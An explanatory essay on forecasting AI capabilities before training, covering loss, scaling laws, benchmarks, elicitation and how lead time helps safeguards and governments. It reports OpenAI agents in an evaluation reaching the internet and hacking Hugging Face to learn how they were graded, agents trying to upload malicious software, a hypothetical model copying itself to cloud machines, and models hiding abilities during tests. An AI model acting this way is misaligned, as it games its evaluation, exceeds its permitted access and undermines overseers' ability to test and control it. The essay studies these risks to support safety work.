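# Predicting AI capabilities before training: why it may matter for safety, and why predicting training loss is not enough

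## What do training loss, benchmark scores and capabilities measure?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that "accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety". GPT-4 was a large language model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and that can then write, answer questions and program. The researchers separately forecast GPT-4's loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and how often it would solve a set of small programming problems. They were more cautious about predicting capabilities, and noted that some remain hard to predict.

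Developers have to commit to a training run before they can test the resulting model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main stage of training takes weeks or months. A forecast made before training is useful only for the quantity it predicts, and people often use "performance" to mean several different quantities.

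### Tokens and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title whose 12 words make 27 tokens. A model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In another of the book's examples, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software writes text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin".

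To measure the quality of these predictions, researchers take real text and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token given probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, one given 0.1 costs 2.30, and one that the model predicted with certainty costs nothing. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The average penalty over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

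L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(actual token | all earlier tokens)

Lower is better. A fall of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the actual tokens about 10% more probability on (geometric) average.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because the earlier part of a text does not fully determine what comes next. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies the lowest possible loss as the conditional entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

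Loss figures are also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it probability 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 nats. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each probability 0.5. The total loss is the same, but the second model's loss per token is half as large. Some researchers therefore report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

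A model can lower its loss on its training text by memorising it. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that text, called the held-out loss or validation loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reserved about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and for GPT-4, OpenAI used internal code that was not in the training data. When forecasters refer to a model's final loss, they usually mean a held-out loss. Its value always depends on the kind of text used. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other sources, such as Wikipedia and books, the loss differed from the main test loss by a roughly constant amount and improved along with it.

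### Parameters, compute and the stages of training

A parameter is one of the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on over 15 trillion tokens.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). To predict one token, the network needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every training token, so that

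C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues, who used this estimate, left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the extra cost of long contexts, so it is an approximation. It is good enough for regulators. In an example from the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is also what the formula gives. Forecasters like to extrapolate along compute because a developer can work it out before the run starts.

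All this describes pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which is often poor at doing what people ask. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction of text, since such requests often come in lists.

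Post-training is everything that developers do to the model's weights after pretraining. They train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then towards responses that people (or other models) preferred, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model is run. A forecast of pretraining loss does not account for the effects of either.

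### From loss to risk

Four quantities are easy to run together:

- loss on a text distribution: the average penalty per token on a stated kind of text;
- a benchmark score: the result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example the percentage of correct answers to the 15,908 questions of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning;
- a capability under stated conditions: what the model can do with a given kind of prompting, tools, time and effort;
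- risk: the harm that may follow once someone can use the capability.

Finding vulnerabilities in software shows how much training loss, benchmark scores and capabilities can differ. Vulnerabilities are mistakes that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check that lets an input overwrite the computer's memory.

The loss on program code is the measure furthest from this ability. Most tokens in a program are brackets, names and routine phrases, and a model that predicts them better has a lower loss whether or not it can recognise a missing check. Suppose that one token in 10,000 bears on a vulnerability, and that a new model gives those tokens a probability of 0.5 where the old model gave them 0.1. That would be a large improvement at the task, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.00016 nats.

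Loss tends to move together with average results over many downstream tasks, which are tasks that differ from the training objective, such as answering exam questions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted these averages against held-out loss, and runs that differed in size and in their use of data fell on a single curve. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found a less consistent relationship among models that differed in only one pretraining setting and were then fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Some models with similar loss ended up with different accuracy, and in some cases the model with the better loss did worse.

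A benchmark comes closer than training loss to measuring an ability, but it often measures a related one instead. *CyberGym* contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent (a model that can call other programs and act on the results) receives the code and a description of the flaw, and has to write a test that reproduces it. When the benchmark appeared, the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. The research group Epoch AI judged it essentially saturated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), meaning that the leading models score near the maximum. But because the agent is given a description, it does not have to find the flaw itself. The security firm Irregular also notes in *FrontierCyber* that when a flaw and its repair are already public, an agent may succeed partly by recalling them. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark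 for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

Evidence about the capability itself has to come from using the model, and the results depend heavily on the conditions of use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But the programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and some of the rise may be due to this funding rather than the model's capability. In curl, a heavily audited code library that maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

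The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and reported its test conditions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model had network access, explicit instructions to attack and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and its results were still improving when the budget ran out. AISI found that a later checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

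Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. How much elicitation is enough is still an open question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point because the result can always be improved. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on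 what the model can do.

Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thinks to look for. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that an ability may stay unknown, even to the developer, until somebody happens to provide the right input. Tests can also overstate what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real-world conditions.

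Risk depends on facts about the world that no test of the model measures. Finding a vulnerability lets a maintainer repair it, but an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit and use it before the repair arrives. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for restricting access. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A model is also less dangerous when only a few dozen security teams can use it than when it is on general sale, even though its scores are the same.

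### Three kinds of forecast

Forecasts also differ in what the forecaster knows. Any of the four quantities can be forecast from information available before the run, from the run itself or from the record of earlier models.

A forecast before training uses only the plan for the run (the size of the model, the data, the compute and the training method) and the results of smaller models trained in the same way. A forecast made after the run has started still counts if it uses no results from that run. OpenAI made its loss forecast for GPT-4 shortly after the run had started, but without any partial results, and it registered its coding forecast before training ended, using only information from before the start. Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI didn't use partial results. Registering a forecast before the run begins, as OpenAI said it planned to do in future, avoids this problem.

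During training, the forecaster also has the first part of the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that they could roughly predict the loss after much longer training by extending the early part of a curve. Language models can now attempt this too. In one case from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received the early trajectory of a small run and its architecture, optimizer and training budget, and had to forecast the training loss that the run would report. The prompt warned it not to assume that this figure was pure cross-entropy, a caution that also applies to people reading loss curves. By then the developer has spent part of the money, but can test the unfinished model directly and can still stop training.

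To forecast capabilities by calendar date, a forecaster plots past models' results against their release dates and extends the trend. This requires no knowledge of any particular run, and the trend combines the effects of larger budgets, better methods and improved post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one such estimate, that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. A developer can use such a trend to estimate how capable the best model will be at a certain date, but not to predict what a planned run with ten times the usual compute will produce. The forecast's errors are measured in time. For example, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

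## Why might forecasting capabilities before training improve safety?

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test the model directly, and tests are better evidence of what the model can do than a forecast. The argument for forecasting anyway is mostly about time. It has five premises:

- Some safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train.
- A model can cause harm before its release.
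- Stopping is harder once the developer has spent the money.
- Evaluators need to know in advance which tests to build.
- Governments need longer notice than developers.

Each premise gives some reason to forecast even if the others are false. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports them to different degrees.

### Safeguards that take longer than training

Developers can prepare some protections in the weeks or months that training takes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI limited the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos Preview in April. Restricting access mostly means deciding who gets an account, which a developer can do after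 the test results come in.

Protections that depend on other people's systems take longer. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The targets they had in mind included hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). An AI developer cannot repair a hospital's computers, but it can hold back its model while the hospital does. This helps only until another developer builds a model with the same ability.

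### A lead-time example

Forecasting a dangerous capability can help a developer prepare a safeguard sooner, even if the forecast date is wrong. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and forecasters in month 0 expect the capability in month 20. The developer starts work in month 8 to finish in time, but the capability arrives 5 months early, in month 15. The safeguard is ready in month 20, so there is a gap of 5 months without it. If the developer had waited for tests to detect the capability, it would have started in month 15 and finished in month 27, with a gap of 12 months instead of 5.

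More generally, let S be the building time, F the month in which forecasters expect the capability and A the month in which it arrives. The developer starts in month F − S, or as soon as tests detect the capability if that comes first. Then

gap = min(S, max(0, F − A))

With a building time of 12 months and an arrival in month 15, different forecasts give these results:

| Forecast arrival | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Gap |
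|---|---|---|---|
| Month 15 | Month 3 | Month 15 | 0 months |
| Month 20 | Month 8 | Month 20 | 5 months |
| Month 25 | Month 13 | Month 25 | 10 months |
| Month 30 | Month 15, on detection | Month 27 | 12 months |
| No forecast | Month 15, on detection | Month 27 | 12 months |

A forecast that is too late by less than the building time still shortens the gap. If it is too late by more than that, it makes no difference, as long as the developer keeps testing. A developer can also allow for error by starting earlier than the forecast requires. With a 5-month buffer, the work in the original example would have started in month 3, and there would have been no gap.

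The size of the error depends partly on whether the pace of development stays the same. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. If progress ran at twice the rate the forecasters assumed, the capability would arrive in month 10 instead of month 20. By then the developer would have done only two months' work, so the gap would be 10 months.

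The developer may hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, so the gap does not necessarily put people in danger. In that case, the gap delays the release, and the forecast shortens the delay by 7 months. Developers therefore also have a commercial reason to forecast.

### What a false alarm costs

Forecasts can also predict a capability too early. Suppose the developer finishes the safeguard in month 20, but the capability still has not appeared by month 40. If the safeguard took 12 months to build at $1 million a month and costs $250,000 a month to maintain, the developer has spent $17 million on protection that nobody has needed.

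It may still have been right to start. In the example, the early start saves 7 unprotected months if the capability does arrive. If each of those months would cause $10 million of expected harm, and p is the probability that the capability arrives, starting early is worthwhile when

p × 7 × 10 > (1 − p) × 17

which is true for any probability above about 20%. If an unprotected month would cause $100 million of harm, a probability of about 2% is enough. Cheap preparations, such as writing tests or deciding who will be responsible, are therefore reasonable even on a weak forecast. Postponing a large training run costs a developer much more, and would need a better one.

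Warnings can also do harm outside the company. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US government and the AI companies had to calm fears about encryption after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets. The flaws behind the warnings were real, but people may take the next warning less seriously if they remember an alarm after which nothing happened.

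### Harm before release

In July 2026, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) treats this as the most prominent of several incidents. In another, OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it.

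In this incident, the test itself caused the harm. A developer that relies on tests to discover a capability has to contain the model before it knows how strong the containment needs to be, so it can only use a forecast or assume the worst. But the incident does not show that a forecast would have prevented the hack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner, so closer monitoring might have been enough.

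Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) identified it as Model 2, and Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was for internal use only. A safeguard due only on the day of release does not address what such a model does inside the company.

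A model could also cause harm through theft, because anyone who copies its weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place before training ends. How much security is worth paying for depends on what the model will be able to do.

### After the money is spent

Suppose a training run costs $300 million, the developer expects the model to earn $450 million, and it would count a certain dangerous capability as a $200 million cost. If the developer learns of the capability before the run, the balance is −$50 million (450 − 300 − 200), and it has a reason not to start. If it learns of the capability with only $50 million left to spend, the balance is $200 million (450 − 50 − 200), and it has a reason to finish. Both decisions are reasonable given the money left to spend, so the same information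 is more valuable before the run starts.

The evidence that developers behave this way is indirect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviews a critic's complaints about Anthropic. One is that the company has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Another is that its revised safety policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the deals were ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility. He also cited the delay of Mythos as a costly step Anthropic had taken for safety.

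So a developer can hold back a finished model, but that is easier than abandoning a run because the company keeps the model and can use or sell it later. The deals also suggest that a forecast made just before a run may come late for this purpose, because by then the developer has committed to paying for the computers, whatever it trains on them.

### Which tests to build

Evaluators can run out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. The results were consistent with capabilities advancing roughly on trend. Using this trend and some information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos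 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic had a similar shortage in February. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model, Claude Opus 4.6. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which are signs that change before the capability arrives.

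With a year's notice, evaluators could have built harder tasks, but only if the forecast had been fairly specific. If evaluators know only that the next model will be better, they cannot tell whether to write longer programming tasks or to test research judgement, where METR also saw Mythos 5 make poor choices.

For other kinds of preparation, a rough expectation has been enough. In a statement quoted by NDTV, Anthropic said it knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that future models would come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model, and delivered the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its researchers had already practised in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models then in use to prepare for obligations that might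 apply later. Such an expectation may come from the trend of earlier models, without a forecast for a particular training run.

### Notice for governments

A company can change its own systems just by deciding to, but a government may first need a law, a budget and trained staff, and has to settle which agency is responsible. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect this, and an agency has to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down.

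Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 possible government responses against a set of crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could use the response in time only if it had prepared beforehand. These ratings are the team's own judgements, with at most two per response, so they only illustrate the problem.

In 2026, officials also reacted after the fact. On September 30, about two months after the Hugging Face hack, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), by the president of METR, covered the hack and ways to anticipate future incidents.

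This premise supports forecasting in general more than forecasting individual runs. If a developer makes a forecast a few weeks before a four-month run, a government that learns of the forecast has perhaps half a year before release. That is enough time to brief an agency, but seldom enough to pass a law. Governments need forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a given date, or forecasts for runs that developers have only begun to plan, if they are to pass laws or approve large budgets in time.

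### When limited capability is the main safeguard

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* of August 2026 that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

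The review's evidence is limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. But if they are right, people are safe from these models largely because of what the models cannot yet do. Developers are working to remove those limits, so a more capable model can end this protection even if nobody makes a mistake.

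A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This protection shows signs of weakening. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

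A useful forecast would therefore estimate when the limit on the relevant ability will end. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. A forecast of average benchmark scores would not establish when that claim will stop being true.

Another reason to forecast deceptive ability before training is that a model that can deceive its overseers might also hide this ability during tests, which could make the tests less reliable just as their results begin to matter. Measurements from smaller models that cannot yet deceive are more trustworthy, but they may not predict what a much larger model can do.

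### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. To fix the problem, every organisation that uses the older methods has to move its own systems to the new standards.

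Both companies had planned to finish their own moves several years from now, but they have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027 and will finish critical systems earlier. The original lead time was therefore long partly because the companies had given the work less priority, and a convincing forecast might have led them to raise it sooner. Organisations with fewer engineers and older equipment will probably find it harder to catch up.

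In their statement, the companies attribute the discovery of these weaknesses to testing and do not mention any earlier forecast of them. They are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many months a forecast might have added.

There had been public signs that AI was becoming good at breaking codes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The next day Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for such an ability to appear, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms.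 Green also allowed that AI might undermine all the mathematical problems that cryptography depends on. Both warnings were about a general ability, and neither included a date for when AI would find weaknesses in cryptography that people were using.

Even an excellent forecast could not have identified the weaknesses, because a forecaster can estimate how good models will become at finding mathematical flaws but not whether a given method has one. Still, a general warning would have been enough to justify advising people to replace the older methods sooner.

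Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act. In this case early testing provided some of the benefit of a forecast, because the companies found the flaws before releasing the models and restricted access to the details. But defenders keep this head start only until someone else finds the same flaws, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

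### Do forecasts speed up development?

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. Developers can calculate the resources a result requires and compare the cost with its value, rather than proceeding by trial and error as they once did. In a small experiment, the researchers measured how well language models of increasing size could recommend products, to show how such an analysis might forecast a model's economic value. If better forecasts attract more money, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner, and the extra warning may not make up for the lost time.

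Loss forecasts already have this effect, so forecasts of dangerous capabilities may add little to it. How much they add depends on the capability. A method that predicts how well a model will exploit software flaws will probably also predict how well it will write software, which customers pay for. A forecast of how much a model will help with biological weapons is much less useful to investors.

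Publishing the analysis behind a forecast may also help competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Forecasters could similarly give the details to evaluators and governments and publish only the result. But outsiders would then have to take the result on trust, and Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep such information secret.

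### Can a forecast make people less safe?

In the lead-time example, a forecast of month 30 did no harm because the developer kept testing and started work when it detected the capability in month 15. If the developer had trusted the forecast and stopped testing, it would have started in month 18 as planned and finished in month 30, leaving a gap of 15 months. Without any forecast, the gap would have been 12 months.

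A government can make the same mistake when preparing for a whole threat. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain, where forecasters correctly expected a pandemic but planners prepared for the wrong one. Influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

Developers can reduce this danger by continuing to test and by planning for a range of dates. If a capability is forecast to arrive between months 14 and 30, a developer whose safeguard takes 12 months to build would start in month 2. This protects people if the capability arrives early, but makes the safeguard more likely to sit unused for a long time, so a wide range brings back the problem of false alarms.

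### Planning without relying on a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments cannot plan only for the most likely future, because experts' estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude and even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as predicted. They therefore propose supplementing existing preparations, which often rank threats by likelihood and impact, with a method for finding responses that are useful in many different futures. Defence planners call this method capability-based planning, where "capability" means something a government can do.

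The method starts with a set of scenarios in four classes: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class, planners choose scenarios to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which makes eight per class. Raters then judge whether each possible response, such as containing a deployed model, applies to a scenario, whether the government could deploy it in time and whether it is necessary. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

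Finally, a government picks a rule for choosing among the responses. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a response applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. Another rule uses only the most severe scenarios. None of the scenarios has a probability.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only responses able to stop the crisis outright. There, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models ranked first, qualifying in 32%. The team had rated only 13 of 65 responses and does not treat the ranking as firm. If the general pattern holds in a fuller study, governments could begin work on some responses without agreeing on which scenarios are likely.

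Preparing for one threat can also help against another, as the move to post-quantum cryptography shows. Cryptographers designed the new standards to withstand quantum computers, and the standards now also protect against weaknesses that AI has found in older methods. But HAWK was also designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI helped to break it, so planners cannot assume that preparing for one threat will protect against another.

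This kind of planning still needs forecasts. The choice of scenarios reflects a view of what AI will be able to do, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their set fits a future of rapid "Take-off" better than a "Slow Burn". Raters also need some idea of how quickly a crisis would develop to judge whether a government could deploy a response in time. And because the full list of responses will cost more than any government can afford, planners have to decide what to build first. Mengesha and colleagues note that they could include predictions by giving some scenarios more weight, but they prefer not to.

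They also want governments to revisit their plans when conditions pass agreed signposts. They describe the tests in developers' if-then commitments, which tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, as tripwires rather than forecasts. But if a safeguard takes 12 months to build, the tripwire has to be set at a level of ability that models reach at least 12 months before they become dangerous. Finding that level requires estimating how much models will improve in a year.

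## How is training loss predicted, and how accurately?

To forecast a large model's loss, developers train smaller models and extend the trend in their losses. The error was 0.2% in one case from 2026 but larger in other tests. Accuracy depends on how far the forecaster extrapolates and how carefully the developer trained the small models.

### From small runs to a forecast

A developer first chooses a recipe, which covers the network's design, the mix of training text and the rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as models grow. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The developer then uses the recipe to train a series of small models, called a model ladder, and tunes the settings. It measures each model's final loss on held-out text, fits a curve of loss against compute, and uses the curve to predict the loss at the compute planned for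 the large run.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those used for each token). The number of layers determines a model's other dimensions, so the proportions stay much the same across sizes. Within an experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. Microsoft AI measures the loss on nearly 40 sets of held-out text, including private code and commissioned mathematics solutions. It then averages the results, giving code half the weight.

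The company uses the fitted curve mostly to compare training recipes. When a new recipe reaches a certain loss, the curve gives the compute that the old recipe would have needed to match it. The developers repeat the comparison at several sizes because the benefit of a change often shrinks as compute grows.

### The formula for compute

The simplest scaling law relates the loss to compute alone:

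L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

- C is the training compute.
- c is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C becomes.
- aC^(−b) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute removes. The value of a depends on the units of compute.
- b is the exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss falls.

Suppose c is 1.7 nats, b is 0.05 and the largest of the small runs has a reducible loss of 1.0, for a total loss of 2.70. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 0.71, so the total loss falls to 1.7 + 0.71 = 2.41.

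The forecaster has to estimate b and c from the small runs. The next table gives the forecasts for slightly different estimates, all starting from the same loss of 2.70:

| Estimates | 1,000 times the compute | 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.05, c = 1.7 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| b = 0.04, c = 1.7 | 2.46 | 2.28 |
| b = 0.06, c = 1.7 | 2.36 | 2.14 |
| b = 0.05, c = 1.6 | 2.38 | 2.15 |

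An error of 0.05 nats is only 2% of the loss, but on this curve a developer would need more than four times the compute to lower the loss by another 0.05 nats.

Researchers usually report the error as a percentage of the observed loss. A team at MIT used this measure to compare over 1,000 scaling laws, according to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. The percentage can make a forecast look better than it is, because much of the loss is irreducible. In the example, a forecast of no improvement from a thousandfold increase in compute would be off by only 12%.

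Developers often cannot estimate b and c separately from small runs. Suppose the developer in the example has three runs, at 1/100, 1/10 and all of the starting compute, with losses of 2.96, 2.82 and 2.70. A curve with no irreducible loss (c = 0) and an exponent of 0.02 passes within 0.005 nats of all three. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so the developer could not tell whether this curve or the one in the example was right. But the curve without irreducible loss gives 2.35 instead of 2.41 at a thousand times the starting compute, and 2.05 instead of 2.20 at a million times.

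*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a formula without irreducible loss predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a public family of language models. Adding the irreducible loss term cut the average error on held-out models from about 22% to 6% for one version of the family, and to 10% for another.

### GPT-4 and a more recent forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code without using partial results from the training run. It did this by fitting a formula with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models it had trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

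GPT-4's final loss was close to the predicted curve. OpenAI described the prediction as highly accurate, but showed the result only in a graph and did not state the size of the error. It also kept the model's size and training compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

A forecast by the Marin team is easier to check, because the team has released its models, its training recipe and the data behind its graphs. Before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, Marin registered a prediction of the model's final loss. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the prediction, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the same series. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. In the worked example, an error of 0.2% would be about 0.005 nats, which is the gain from roughly 15% more compute.

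Both of these forecasts succeeded, but developers have less reason to publish forecasts that failed. The two cases still show that a developer with a consistent training recipe can predict the loss of a much larger training run.

### Why loss is easier to predict than most results

The loss responds to small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 0.010 to 0.012, its most likely answer probably stays the same, so its score on a test that counts correct answers doesn't change, but its loss on that token falls by 0.18 nats.

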